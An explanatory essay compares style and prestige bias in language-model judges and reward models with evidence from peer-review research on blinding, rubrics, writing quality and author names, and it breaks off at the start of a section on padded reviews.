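# Style bias in language model judges and what peer review research says about correcting it

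## Model judges, peer reviewers and what counts as style bias

A model judge is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT, that people use to score or compare pieces of text. Researchers began using model judges because human graders are slow and expensive. These models grade other models' answers and, more recently, scientific papers. Their judgments often change with features that have little to do with content, such as bullet points, length and a confident tone. Human peer reviewers have related biases toward fluent prose and famous names, and journals, conferences and funders have tested remedies for decades. Comparing the two kinds of judge requires defining bias precisely enough to measure it.

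### What a model judge does

Most model judges work in one of two ways. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers and returns A, B or, if the instructions allow it, a tie. Suppose the question is why the sky is blue. Answer A explains that air scatters blue light more than red, and answer B says the colour is reflected from the sea. A competent judge returns A. In pointwise scoring, the judge receives one text and returns a number or grade, so answer A might get 5 out of 5 for accuracy. Scales vary. One dataset in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses three levels, while Soumik (2026) tested a rubric in *Judging the Judges* with five criteria, each scored from 1 to 5.

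The wording of the prompt matters nearly as much as the choice of model. In *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, Wei, He and colleagues (2024) define a judge as a model plus a prompt template, the fixed wording that surrounds the texts. They tested three OpenAI models with up to ten templates each and measured how often each judge picked the answer that humans preferred both when it came first and when it came second. Some judges did so less than 20% of the time, and none reached 70%.

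Model judges do three main jobs. The first is to stand in for human graders on chatbot benchmarks such as MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. For the other two, developers use a close relative, the reward model, which is usually a language model trained further to return a single number for each response. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers use these numbers to adjust a model after its initial training, or to pick the best of several draft answers. A reward model that overrates long answers will therefore tend to produce a long-winded chatbot.

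The newest use of model judges is reviewing papers. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, call this the largest deployment to date. According to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), humans made all the decisions, and the AI system received only the anonymous PDF. King and Worthington used a model judge to decide whether human or AI reviews were better. They also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to check that the judge wasn't simply favoring AI prose.

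### How peer review works

A journal editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, who write reports and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. The editor then decides. A conference handles many papers at once, through a committee. In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, Verma (2026) reports that AAAI's 2026 conference received nearly 29,000 submissions and had a committee of 28,000 people. A funder such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF) collects ratings of research proposals from outside experts and funds those rated above a cutoff. Almost none of the reviewers are paid, and many are graduate students or junior academics.

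In single-blind review, the reviewer knows who wrote the paper but the author doesn't know who reviewed it. In double-blind review, neither knows the other's identity. Blinding, which here means hiding the author from the judge, used to be done by hand. Boudreau's *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* describes a 1990 trial at the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* in which an assistant retyped title pages and covered names with opaque tape. About a quarter of the reviewers still worked out who the authors were.

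### Same substance, different verdict

A text's substance is its claims, evidence and reasoning, and its style is how it presents them. Some style cues are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. Other cues, such as fluency, are harder to count.

A judge shows style bias when changing a text's style, but not its substance, changes the verdict. It shows prestige bias when changing the author's name, institution or seniority, but not the text, changes the verdict. Both definitions are counterfactual because they compare the judge's actual verdict with the one the same judge would have given if only the style, or only those details about the author, had been different.

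Longer answers may win more often because they contain more, not because the judge has a length bias. Reber and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which negative texts also have more typos. Comparing average scores for positive and negative texts would then measure the effect of typos as well, and could show a large effect of sentiment for a reward model that ignores sentiment completely. They instead want the average of R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)), where R is the reward, X the prompt, and Y(1) and Y(0) are two versions of a response that differ in only one attribute.

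A new title page is enough to make a pair of papers that differ only in prestige, but making a pair that differs only in style requires rewriting the text, which can change other things too. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) treats perfect textual counterfactuals as unattainable and uses a language model to approximate them. Reber and colleagues found that a model asked to change only the sentiment of a text nearly always fixes its typos too. They therefore rewrite the text twice and compare the first rewrite with the second, so that both have had their typos fixed and the effect cancels. This method gives the right average if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and simply add to the reward.

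Measured length bias can depend heavily on how it is defined. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) define it as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict across ordinary pairs of answers. For Llama 3.3 70B they got 0.0011, which is almost zero. Soumik tested the same model on pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, and got +0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1. The scales and prompts differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but only the padded pairs were meant to hold the substance fixed.

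### Bias, noise and better papers

Boudreau offers a compact way to keep track of why one evaluation differs from another. For reviewer *i* and submission *j*:

evaluation(*i*, *j*) = g(Q(*j*), A(*j*), R(*i*), S) + error(*i*, *j*)

Q stands for the submission and its quality, A for the author's attributes, and R for the reviewer's. S stands for the system, which covers how submissions are assigned, what information reviewers have, and how scores are combined. The function g is unknown, and the error term is idiosyncratic variation.

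Suppose one paper scores 7 and another scores 5. If the first has better experiments, the difference is due to Q, and the reviewers are doing their job. If the papers are identical apart from the names on them, the difference is due to A, which is prestige bias. If two reviewers from different specialties disagree about the same paper, the difference is due to R. Boudreau argues that this kind of disagreement needn't be noise or bias, because experts trained on different problems attend to different parts of a paper. The error term should include only the variation that Q, A and R don't explain.

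The notation does not distinguish legitimate influences from illegitimate ones. Reviewers cannot observe a paper's true quality at the time of review, so they may have sensible reasons to consider the author's record. "Prestige bias" therefore means the effect of an author's name, whether or not that effect is a mistake.

Style has no separate variable because it is part of Q. Defining style bias therefore requires splitting Q into substance and style, then asking whether g changes when only the style does. Boudreau is sceptical of such splits, arguing that no experimenter can separate the framing, rigour and novelty of a real paper. This seems right for full scientific papers, or at least right often enough to be a concern, since rewriting an introduction can easily change what the paper claims. It is much less of a concern when comparing versions of a three-paragraph answer with and without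 bullet points.

An author's name and affiliation also signal several things at once. In 1982 Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted published psychology papers under the names of invented authors from places like the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential". Boudreau points out that such an affiliation suggests weak training and few resources, as well as a lack of fame.

The same letters apply to a model judge, where R is the model and S covers the prompt template, the order of the answers and the rule for combining verdicts. Wei and colleagues call the error term "flipping noise", the probability *q* that a judge reverses its verdict when it gets exactly the same input again. Even on its least random setting, GPT-4o repeated its verdict only about 97% of the time.

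If a judge's underlying rate of choosing some answer is *p* and noise flips its verdict with probability *q*, the observed rate is *q* + (1 − 2*q*)*p*. Noise therefore moves every rate towards one half and shrinks the gap between two conditions by a factor of 1 − 2*q*. With *q* = 0.05, a true gap of 0.40 between formatted and plain answers shows up as 0.36. Noise thus tends to hide bias, and averaging over many runs removes the noise but not the bias.

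### A score for bias

Soumik measures bias with pairs of answers whose content is the same, so that the right verdict is always a tie. Any lean in one direction is then bias by construction. The score is

b = P(prefers target) − P(prefers non-target)

where the target is the version that the suspected bias would favour, such as the formatted one. The score runs from −1 to 1. Take 50 pairs with identical content, and suppose the judge picks the formatted version 40 times, picks the plain version 4 times and calls 6 ties. Then b = 40/50 − 4/50 = 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72, a strong preference for formatting. This is not an extreme invention: the five judges in the study scored between 0.10 and 0.76.

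In the original pairs, the formatted answer always came first, so a judge that always picked the first answer would have scored 1, the maximum. Soumik added a mirrored copy of every pair and averaged the two sets, which gives such a judge a score of 0. A score of 0 does not show that a judge is accurate, however. A judge that correctly calls 50 ties has b = 0, and so does one that chooses at random and picks the formatted version 25 times and the plain version 25 times.

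### The trouble with clarity

Clarity is style by the definition above, since it concerns how a text presents its content, but review forms routinely include it as a criterion. Reviewers in the 1990 journal trial graded manuscripts on presentation as well as on originality and methods, and Soumik's rubric has separate lines for clarity and accuracy. A judge using that rubric arguably shouldn't declare a tie between two answers of equal substance if one is a wall of text and the other is laid out in orderly steps.

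*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the definition of style bias depend on the criterion, which seems right. Moving a text from a casual to a formal register should change a verdict on tone, but not a verdict on whether the claims fit the evidence. On this view, a judge may give the clearer paper a higher mark for clarity, but has a style bias if the mark for soundness rises too. This is easy to check with separate scores. It is harder with a single overall verdict, because nobody has specified how much credit clarity deserves.

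Failing that, one can ask people. Soumik had two annotators choose between formatted and plain versions of 30 answers, and they chose the formatted one 57% of the time, against 73% or more for four of the five model judges. That suggests the judges were rewarding more than readability. But one annotator was the study's author, and the two agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, so the human yardstick is itself pretty wobbly. (Whether clear writing is also evidence of careful work is a separate dispute.)

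Expressed confidence raises a similar problem. Changing "may improve performance" to "substantially improves performance" changes the tone, but it also makes a stronger claim. Chen and colleagues count this as a change of substance when the criterion is whether the evidence supports a claim, and they deliberately exclude changes in hedging from their list of harmless edits. A judge that marks down the bolder version of a scientific paper may well be correct.

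### Indifference, reliability and accuracy

People trying to fix a judge may want at least three different things. One is indifference to a cue, meaning that the verdict doesn't change when only formatting, length or the author's name does. Another is reliability, meaning that independent judgements of the same text agree. A third is accuracy, meaning that the verdict is right. The distinction matters because a judge can do well on one and badly on another, but the literature uses these terms loosely. For example, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* uses "reliability" to cover both accuracy and robustness to bias.

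A model judge can be reliable and still be biased. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had test-retest reliability above 0.95 but clearly favoured answers in a particular position. Qwen favoured one position about 69% of the time.

A judge that ignores irrelevant changes can still be useless if it also ignores relevant ones. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether scientific claims overreached their evidence, using some edits that should leave the verdict unchanged and others that should change it. The judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the first kind but changed it on only 31.9% of the second. Nearly all earlier work on judge bias had tested only the first kind.

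Hiding names doesn't guarantee that a model's reviews are reliable or accurate. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 recently published journal articles under a blinded protocol. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of them and another for 100%. This disagreement shows poor reliability, but not which model was wrong, since published papers have flaws too. To test accuracy better, Hamroun planted one methodological or statistical error in each paper, and the models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of these errors.

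Human panels are an imperfect standard. When a second set of experts re-rated 150 NSF proposals around 1980, their average scores correlated with the originals at 0.60 to 0.66, and Boudreau reports that the funding decision would have changed for 25% to 30% of the proposals. New scientific papers also have no answer key, so researchers rely on planted errors or on what happens to a paper later.

Model judges of chatbot answers are usually checked against human preferences. Chen and colleagues found that a rule using only surface features could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public test sets. A judge with a strong style bias could therefore look fairly accurate on them.

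So a remedy has to be checked against the aim it serves, and preferably against the others too. A standard fix for position bias is to run each comparison twice with the answers swapped, and to record a tie if the verdicts disagree. This more or less guarantees that the order of the answers doesn't affect the final verdict. In Soumik's tests, it slightly raised agreement with human labels for all five judges on MT-Bench, though only one gain was statistically significant. On LLMBar, a test set in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially attractive, agreement fell for all five because the swap turned correct verdicts into ties. GPT-4o's agreement dropped from 73.4% to 62.3%.

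## Four views on what peer review can teach about model judges

People who study peer review disagree about how to fix it, and so about what is worth trying on a model judge. Some want explicit criteria, and others want to hide whatever causes the bias. A third group argues from field experiments that changing the procedure rarely changes the verdict. A fourth thinks polish and reputation are useful evidence that a judge shouldn't ignore. Someone could reasonably combine these views, for example by hiding authors' names while still giving credit for clear writing. Most of the people below were writing about human reviewers, so some of the predictions about model judges go beyond what they argued.

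### Structure as the remedy

Turner (2026), in *Rubrics, Not Vibes*, describes finishing 18 grant reviews and not trusting the scores, which had varied with a proposal's place in the stack, the time since Turner's last meal and how full the coffee cup was. Turner quotes Michael Inzlicht, another academic, who had the same doubts after sorting 200 job applications and thought an AI with a well-written rubric would have done better.

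On this view, a rubric makes a judgement checkable. A bare score of 4 for a proposal gives an editor little to check, but if a reviewer gives the statistics a 2 because the sample is too small, the editor can look at the sample. A model can also apply the same criteria to the fiftieth proposal as to the first without getting tired. Turner goes further and expects that a model with a good rubric won't put eloquence above rigour or "be swayed by institutional prestige".

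Turner's main evidence is OpenEval, a system that Booeshaghi, Luebbert and Pachter used to extract nearly 2 million claims from 16,087 manuscripts at the journal *eLife*. Where the AI and the human reviewers assessed the same result, they agreed 81% of the time and flatly disagreed 0.7% of the time. The AI covered an average of 92.8% of a manuscript's claims, and the humans covered 68.1%. Agreement was highest on claims backed by data or citations and lowest on inference and speculation, which Turner takes to mean that judgements converge where criteria are explicit. This reading is reasonable, but the comparison didn't vary the rubric, and two judges who both like polished prose would also agree.

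Turner, Agnieszka Swiatecka-Urban and Arjun Krishnan develop the case in a longer paper. According to Turner's summary, *Structured AI Integration as Quality Control for Peer Review* (2026), they would use AI to score systematically against a rubric and leave novelty, feasibility and creative leaps to people. They would also use it to check the reviews themselves, for instance by flagging a score that doesn't match the comments beneath it. To guard against laziness, Turner's earlier post proposes that the human reviewer submit an assessment before seeing the AI's, and that the editor look at any large gap between them. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), in *Management Science*, similarly proposes a language model as a structured frontline reviewer.

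Akhil Bhardwaj objects that a peer has a stake in a field's arguments and a model has none. Turner partly agrees, but replies that the typical reviewer is tired and overcommitted, and that AI should be compared with that person. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, by Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues, makes the same comparison and cites an average agreement of about 0.17 between journal reviewers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

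But Porsdam Mann and colleagues also list checklists among the reforms that have disappointed in practice. The case for rubrics therefore depends on structure working better for models than it has for people. It might, because a developer can force a model to do each step separately. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) altered six British grant proposals to test whether models noticed weaknesses in areas such as the budget, timeline and clarity. Section-by-section review detected more weaknesses and gave more reliable scores than either a single pass or a simulated panel of experts. Six proposals is a small sample, though, and better detection doesn't show that a judge has stopped rewarding style.

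If this view is right, a model judge that scores explicit criteria should show less style and prestige bias than either human reviewers or the same judge giving an overall impression. It should also be more reliable. Turner concedes that changing the prompt can easily sway an AI review, which suggests that whoever writes the rubric has a lot of influence over the result.

### Removing the cue

In *No Peeking*, Ballantyne and Celniker (2024) base a general case for blinding on the idea that a cue can't affect a judge who never sees it. They call information "task-irrelevant" when it isn't good evidence for the question the reviewer has to answer, and they argue that editors should hide such information unless hiding it has a significant downside. In their view, good intentions aren't enough, because people often don't notice their own biases. They cite an experiment in which reviewers were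 more likely to recommend accepting a manuscript when they saw a Nobel laureate's name on it.

Whether information is relevant depends on what is being judged. A study's results matter to its conclusions, but a reviewer who dislikes the results may mark down the methods. Ballantyne and Celniker therefore favour tiered review, in which reviewers judge the methods before they see the data. A model judge could treat style similarly, scoring soundness from a plain version of a text and clarity from the original.

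Ballantyne and Celniker claim that blinding makes review more impartial, but they say that "impartiality does not entail accuracy". They do expect accuracy to improve over many reviews, since blinding removes one source of error. This is a weaker claim, and it depends on the hidden information being useless.

The Space Telescope Science Institute, which allocates observing time on the Hubble telescope, adopted anonymous proposals in 2018 for much the same reason. Watkins (2023), in *Dual-Anonymous Peer Review (DAPR)*, tells reviewers that the aim is to shift their attention from the team to the science, and that the method doesn't require removing every clue to the applicants' identities. Physics Today's *Dual-anonymous peer review gains traction* reports evidence that the change is reducing bias against women and early-career scientists.

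It is easy to delete an author's name from a text before a model judges it, but impossible to delete the style, because any wording has one. The nearest alternative is style neutralisation, which rewrites every text in the same style. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a language model rewrote answers by two other models into a common style before those two models judged them. The self-preference score of one judge, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 18.7% to 7.2%. Some self-preference remained, perhaps because a model also favours the content of its own answers.

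The main advantage of this view is that it doesn't depend on a theory of how judges think. Hiding a cue completely must remove its effect, whether the judge is a professor or a language model, and hiding it partially should shrink the effect roughly in proportion. The view supports no firm prediction about whether the resulting verdicts will be right.

### Procedure changes behaviour more than judgement

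Kevin Boudreau, an economist at Northeastern University, makes the most thorough case for modest expectations. He counts 52 experiments in his review, although his table lists 54. Each study had to appear in a peer-reviewed journal by the end of 2025 and test a change within a working review system at a journal, conference or funder. These criteria exclude working papers, conference proceedings and organisations' internal evaluations.

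That rule is a sensible way to keep standards up, but it excludes much of the research closest to model judges, because computer scientists often publish in proceedings. Boudreau checked a 2022 survey of peer review experiments that concentrated on computer science conferences, and only 2 of its studies met his rule. In the longer 2025 version, 18 did. His table also has no category for experiments on writing quality. About a third of the studies concern blinding, and most of the others concern things like training, deadlines, payment and who reviews. His evidence is therefore much more about prestige and procedure than about writing quality.

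Boudreau draws three conclusions:

1. Interventions change what reviewers do more than what they conclude. Cash payments, for example, produced more completed reviews without measurably changing their judgements.
2. Evaluations depend heavily on who does them. In an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, small random differences in how close reviewers' expertise was to a proposal moved scores by nearly a point.
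3. Review works better as a filter for poor submissions than as a ranking of good ones. In one trial, reviewers named only a minority of the errors planted in a manuscript, but only about 7% of the reviews recommended accepting it.

His explanation is that the quality of new research is hard to judge. A deadline or a checklist can change how hard reviewers work but can't give them expertise they lack. Experts agree more about bad papers because spotting a basic flaw takes only common knowledge of the field, while ranking two excellent papers takes knowledge that few people have, or that nobody has yet.

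The first conclusion is better supported for deadlines and payments than for names. Boudreau includes blinding among the interventions with limited effects on evaluations, but he also concludes that visible names change scores and decisions. The third conclusion has a base-rate problem, because selective journals reject most submissions. A high rejection rate for bad papers therefore isn't by itself much evidence that reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones. Boudreau has better evidence, since reviewers also agree with each other more about weak submissions, but he accepts that the way scoring scales work may explain some of this.

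Boudreau applies only the third conclusion to AI. He thinks automation is promising for filtering, which relies on standards people can write down, and much less promising for ranking the best work. If the other two conclusions also hold for model judges, a new rubric or prompt should change the written review more than the verdict, while a different model should change the verdict a great deal. Wei and colleagues' tests of chatbot judges give some reason to doubt the prediction about rubrics and prompts, because the prompt mattered so much in those tests.

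### Cues as evidence

The case against blinding starts where Boudreau does, with the fact that reviewers can't observe quality directly. Suppose that 60% of papers by well-known authors are good, against 20% of papers by unknown ones, and that a reviewer likes 70% of good papers and 30% of bad ones. If the reviewer likes a paper, Bayes' rule puts the chance that it is good at 78% when the author is well known and 37% when the author isn't. These numbers are invented, but if anything like them held, a reviewer who ignored the name would be discarding useful evidence.

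A better reviewer might like 95% of good papers and only 5% of bad ones. The chances then become 97% and 83%, so the name matters much less. Taylor and Yildirim (2011), in *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation*, reach a similar result in a fuller economic model. In their model, an evaluator does better with names visible when the signal of a project's quality is imprecise, and better with blind review when it is precise.

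Showing names also has a drawback in Taylor and Yildirim's model, because an evaluator who knows authors' abilities ends up too lenient with the able and too strict with the rest. Blind review often gives authors better incentives because everyone faces the same standard, even though it ignores information that would help in picking projects. The model therefore supports using reputation only under some conditions.

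The condition about imprecise signals is a problem for model judges. In Chen and colleagues' study, judges changed their verdict on only about a third of the edits that should have changed it. If a judge assesses content that poorly, an informative cue helps it more, and hiding the cue could make its verdicts worse.

Some people who run review processes hold this view less formally. In *An Interview with Amitabh Chandra* (Slusky, 2019), Chandra, then editor of the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, said that clear and accessible writing was the best single predictor of acceptance. His idea of clear writing includes explaining where a paper's argument breaks down, which is substance as well as style. However, acceptance isn't the same as quality, and reviewers biased towards good prose would produce the same pattern.

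When the Space Telescope Science Institute asked astronomers about anonymous proposals, roughly half of those who replied had objections. One worry was that telescope time would go to people who didn't know what they were doing, institute astronomer Lou Strolger told the radio reporter Greenfieldboyce. This objection is stronger for proposals than for finished papers, because a proposal's success depends on whether the team can carry it out.

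Ballantyne and Celniker consider a hard case of this kind, in which 95% of an author's past papers are good and the reviewer's own judgement is less reliable than that. They reply that reviewers rarely know an author's success rate, because the public record leaves out failures and authors can keep a reputation after they stop producing the work that earned it.

A field experiment also counts against the strong form of this view. Uchida, in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, had two blind and two non-blind reviewers assess each of 657 conference submissions, then collected citations and publication records five years later. As CEPR's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025) reports, the blind scores predicted these outcomes as well as the others did. If well-known authors attract citations partly through fame, the non-blind scores should have had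 an advantage, which makes the result more persuasive. (This is also one of the experiments that Boudreau's rule leaves out, as a working paper.)

Polished writing may be losing whatever value it had as evidence of a paper's quality. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models a journal where authors use AI to polish papers and reviewers use it to write plausible reports with little work. In this model, once the AI is good enough, reviewers' effort collapses and the signals that editors rely on become less informative. Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III* reports that the journal's submissions have risen 42% since ChatGPT's launch, mainly because of AI-generated text of lower quality than human writing.

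If cues such as reputation and polish carry information, removing them should lower a judge's accuracy, most of all when the judge is bad at reading the content. The two cues need separate tests because anyone can now produce fluent prose with almost no effort, while a long record of good papers still takes decades to build.

### Questions that divide the views

How much peer review can teach about model judges depends largely on whether people and models share the same biases. Turner expects models to be less susceptible to style than people, but most of the judges in Soumik's tests favoured formatting more than the human annotators did. If the biases differ in size or kind, a remedy that barely reduces bias in people might greatly reduce it in models, or the reverse.

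Hiding a cue does more harm when the cue is informative about quality. An author's name, a paper's clarity and an answer's bullet points may differ in how informative they are. Testing this requires a measure of quality that the cue hasn't affected, and it is doubtful that citations qualify.

Blinding also depends on how well the cue can be hidden. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2017) found that 74% to 90% of reviews at computer science conferences contained no correct guess of an author's identity. Ballantyne and Celniker cite success rates for blinding of 53% to 79% across disciplines. A model judge may recognise a paper from its training data, and a rewrite that removes style may also remove some of the argument.

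Rubrics help mainly when the criterion scores determine the overall grade. A judge can score five criteria carefully and still base the final grade on a general impression. Combining the scores by a fixed rule prevents this, but it doesn't help if the judge's preference for the prose has already raised all five scores.

It is also unclear how well findings about human reviewers apply to models, which developers can retrain and rerun. A developer can have a model read a paper thousands of times, changing one detail and leaving it no memory of earlier readings, which an editor can't do with a reviewer. Boudreau attributes his weak results to the difficulty of giving reviewers new expertise, which retraining might give a model. But rerunning a model won't average out its bias the way a varied panel of reviewers might average out theirs.

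## How far human reviewers reward polish and prestige

In the most useful experiments on reviewer bias, different reviewers read the same text with one thing changed, such as the prose, the length or the author's name. Reviewers respond to such changes, but the size of the effect varies widely. A famous university affiliation made no detectable difference in one experiment, while a famous author's name made favourable verdicts six times as common in another.

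### What six hours of editing can do

In *Writing Matters* (2023), Feld, Lines and Ross tested the effect of good prose by comparing two versions of the same papers. They collected 30 economics papers from 22 PhD students at New Zealand universities, only four of whom were native English speakers. Two professional editors spent a combined six hours on each paper. One reorganised the text, the other polished the sentences, and the student then checked that the meaning had not changed.

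Thirty economists each judged five papers in the original version and five others in the edited version, and 18 writing experts did the same. Nobody saw both versions of a paper or knew about the editing, and only six economists guessed that the study was about writing.

The writing experts rated the edited papers 0.60 standard deviations (SD) better written, or 1.22 points on an 11-point scale. The economists rated the edited papers' overall quality 0.20 SD higher, or 0.4 points. They also said they were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept an edited paper for a conference, up from about 59%, and rated its chance of appearing in a good journal 4.1 percentage points higher, up from 33%. For comparison, Feld and colleagues cite a study of one economics journal in which having once been an editor's colleague raised an author's chance of avoiding desk rejection by 3.7 percentage points.

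The economists also scored the writing, and they rated the edited prose only 0.20 SD better, a third of the gain that the writing experts saw. Their rating of the paper as a whole rose by about the same amount. If they had been deliberately rewarding good writing, the writing score should have risen more. Perhaps a smoother introduction makes the whole paper seem better, and readers don't realize that the prose is the reason. But both estimates are noisy, and the one for writing falls just short of statistical significance.

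Feld and colleagues' conclusion that editing is especially useful for badly written papers is plausible, but their study can't really support it. Editing the 15 worst-written originals raised the economists' quality ratings by 0.29 SD and the chance of conference acceptance by 11.1 points. For the other 15, the gains were 0.12 SD and 5.8 points, neither significant. The differences in gains between the two groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41 and 0.35).

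The study measured style bias only if the editors changed nothing but the style. Their guideline required them to check that each abstract gave the research question, the method and the main findings. Adding a missing finding changes an abstract's substance, at least for someone who reads little else. The guideline also required them to remove hedges such as "I would argue", unless this might mislead readers, and removing a hedge can change the substance too. Feld and colleagues think it highly unlikely that the technical content changed, since the editors had no training in economics and the students had instructions to leave the content alone. Their argument is convincing about the regressions, but less so about how the papers framed them.

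The economists also spent a median of only 4.5 minutes on each paper. The editors had concentrated on the title, abstract and introduction, which is roughly what someone can read in that time. Feld and colleagues accept that the result therefore applies best to conference screening and to journal editors' decisions about which papers to send out for review. A clumsy introduction might matter less to a referee who spends a day on a paper, or it might annoy them more.

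The study also has a conflict of interest, because two of its three authors, Corinna Lines and Libby Ross, worked for Write Limited, the consultancy whose staff did the editing. Ross edited all 30 papers. But the team registered the design in advance, and the judges didn't know which papers the editors had worked on, so it is hard to see how the conflict could have produced the result. An estimate of 0.2 SD is probably about right for quick judgements of students' papers, but it combines the effects of clearer sentences and better organisation.

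### Clarity or the look of expertise

An older experiment suggests the opposite. J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School tested the Dr. Fox hypothesis, which holds that an unintelligible message from a legitimate source makes its author seem more competent, perhaps because people want to justify the time they spent on it. The hypothesis is named after "Dr. Fox", an actor who gave a nonsensical lecture on game theory to audiences of psychiatrists, educators and other professionals, who found it clear and stimulating.

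Armstrong (1980), in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, rewrote the concluding sections of four management papers with shorter sentences and easier words. He also wrote a more difficult version of two of them. Thirty-two management professors read one version of each passage and rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7. The simplified versions averaged 3.3 and the originals 4.1. The gap varied widely. The rating for one passage fell from 4.6 to 2.9 when simplified, while another fell only from 3.6 to 3.5.

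The professors marked down simple prose, but they didn't reward prose that was harder than the original. The two difficult versions scored 3.6 and 4.1, slightly below their originals at 3.9 and 4.3. Armstrong also found a correlation of about 0.7 between the prestige of ten management journals and how hard they were to read, but prestigious journals may cover harder topics. Armstrong (2005) reports in *Readability and Prestige in Scientific Journals* that Hartley, Trueman and Meadows later examined whether difficult writing brings prestige and concluded that the evidence was not strong.

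The two experiments may conflict less than they seem to, because they changed the text by very different amounts. Armstrong measured difficulty with the Gunning Fog Index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs:

G = 0.4(S + W)

S is the average number of words per sentence and W is the percentage of words with three or more syllables. A text with 20-word sentences in which 20% of the words are that long scores 0.4 × 40 = 16, about the level of a final-year university student. The original passages scored between 14.0 and 16.7. The simplified ones scored between 7.6 and 10.2, far below the score of even the easiest journal. On a similar index, the New Zealand editors lowered the average introduction's score only from 15.3 to 14.7.

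One study made academic prose slightly easier to read, and the other simplified it to a ninth-grade level. Reviewers may like clarity as long as the text still looks like research, which would explain both results, although nobody has tested this directly. The results may also differ for more ordinary reasons. Feld and colleagues point out that the earlier experiment was small and didn't use professional editors, and that attitudes to plain language have changed since 1980.

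The New Zealand study can't show whether economists reward clarity or the appearance of competence, because good editing provides both. Of the qualities the writing experts scored, freedom from mistakes improved the most, by 0.67 SD. Spelling mistakes rarely stop an economist from following an argument, but they may suggest a careless or inexperienced author. Separating the two explanations requires comparing texts that are equally easy to understand but differ in whether they contain errors.

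### Grammar as a clue to the author

In *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020) tried to write such texts. They started with four abstracts, mostly about language and its disorders. One Chinese speaker translated each abstract into Chinese, and another translated it back into English. The team then corrected any scientific errors but kept the non-standard grammar. For example, "development of tone in bilingual children" became "development of the tone in bilingual child". Scholars rated the scientific quality of the abstracts on a five-point scale.

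In the planned analysis, the non-standard versions got lower ratings, with a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. But of the 102 respondents, six got a faulty survey that didn't display the abstracts, and another 43 rated none of them. Because of a further error, half the participants saw all four abstracts in standard English. When Politzer-Ahles and colleagues dropped everyone who hadn't rated all four, the p-value rose to 0.18. When they compared only the two abstracts that appeared in both versions, it was 0.21. The non-standard versions got lower ratings in every analysis, but the researchers rightly call the results inconclusive. They also didn't check that readers understood both versions equally well, which was the point of the design.

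A far larger study has no shortage of data but can't hold the papers fixed. Lepp and Smith (2025), in *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, analysed 76,453 reviews of 20,827 submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference that hides authors' names from reviewers. They trained a language model to label each sentence of a review as praise or criticism of qualities such as clarity and novelty. They then compared the reviews with the share of a paper's authors who came from institutions in countries where English is less widely spoken. (They counted a country as such if Stanford University requires an English test from its applicants.)

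Papers with more of these authors received lower ratings, less praise for clarity and more criticism of it. The differences were small. On a standardised scale, the coefficient for the overall rating was −0.042 before ChatGPT's release and −0.026 afterwards, and the coefficient for criticism of clarity fell from 0.022 to 0.011.

Lepp and Smith describe this as significant bias, which goes beyond the evidence. Some of the papers may really have been less clear, and nobody compared two versions of the same paper. An author's country is also a crude measure of language background, since Stanford's rule puts Sweden and Germany in the same group as China. The study also can't show that ChatGPT caused the later decline.

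Lepp interviewed 14 people involved in the conference, 13 of whom had a first language other than English. Several described how a missing plural can lead a reviewer to suspect that the author is not a native English speaker, and therefore that the science is weaker. One reviewer from China admitted grading papers more harshly when they seemed to come from there.

Grammatical errors became rarer after ChatGPT appeared, but some reviewers began to treat flowery phrasing and words like "delve" as signs of ChatGPT, and ChatGPT use as a sign that the author was not a native English speaker. One interviewee said "It's damned if you do! Damned if you don't!" when she realised that AI polish reduced her trust in a paper, as grammatical errors did.

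Fourteen volunteers can't show how common such reasoning is. But their accounts do complicate the line between style bias and prestige bias, because a reviewer who never sees a name may still guess at the author from the prose and judge the paper accordingly. A study that changes only the grammar would record this as style bias, even though the reviewer is reacting to an imagined person. (What polished prose now indicates about a paper is a separate question.)

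### Padding

Length is easier to manipulate than grammar because an experimenter can add words without adding information. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, did this at the 2022 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a major machine learning conference. They lengthened reviews rather than papers, but the experiment is still relevant to model judges, which often compare short pieces of prose about as long as a review.

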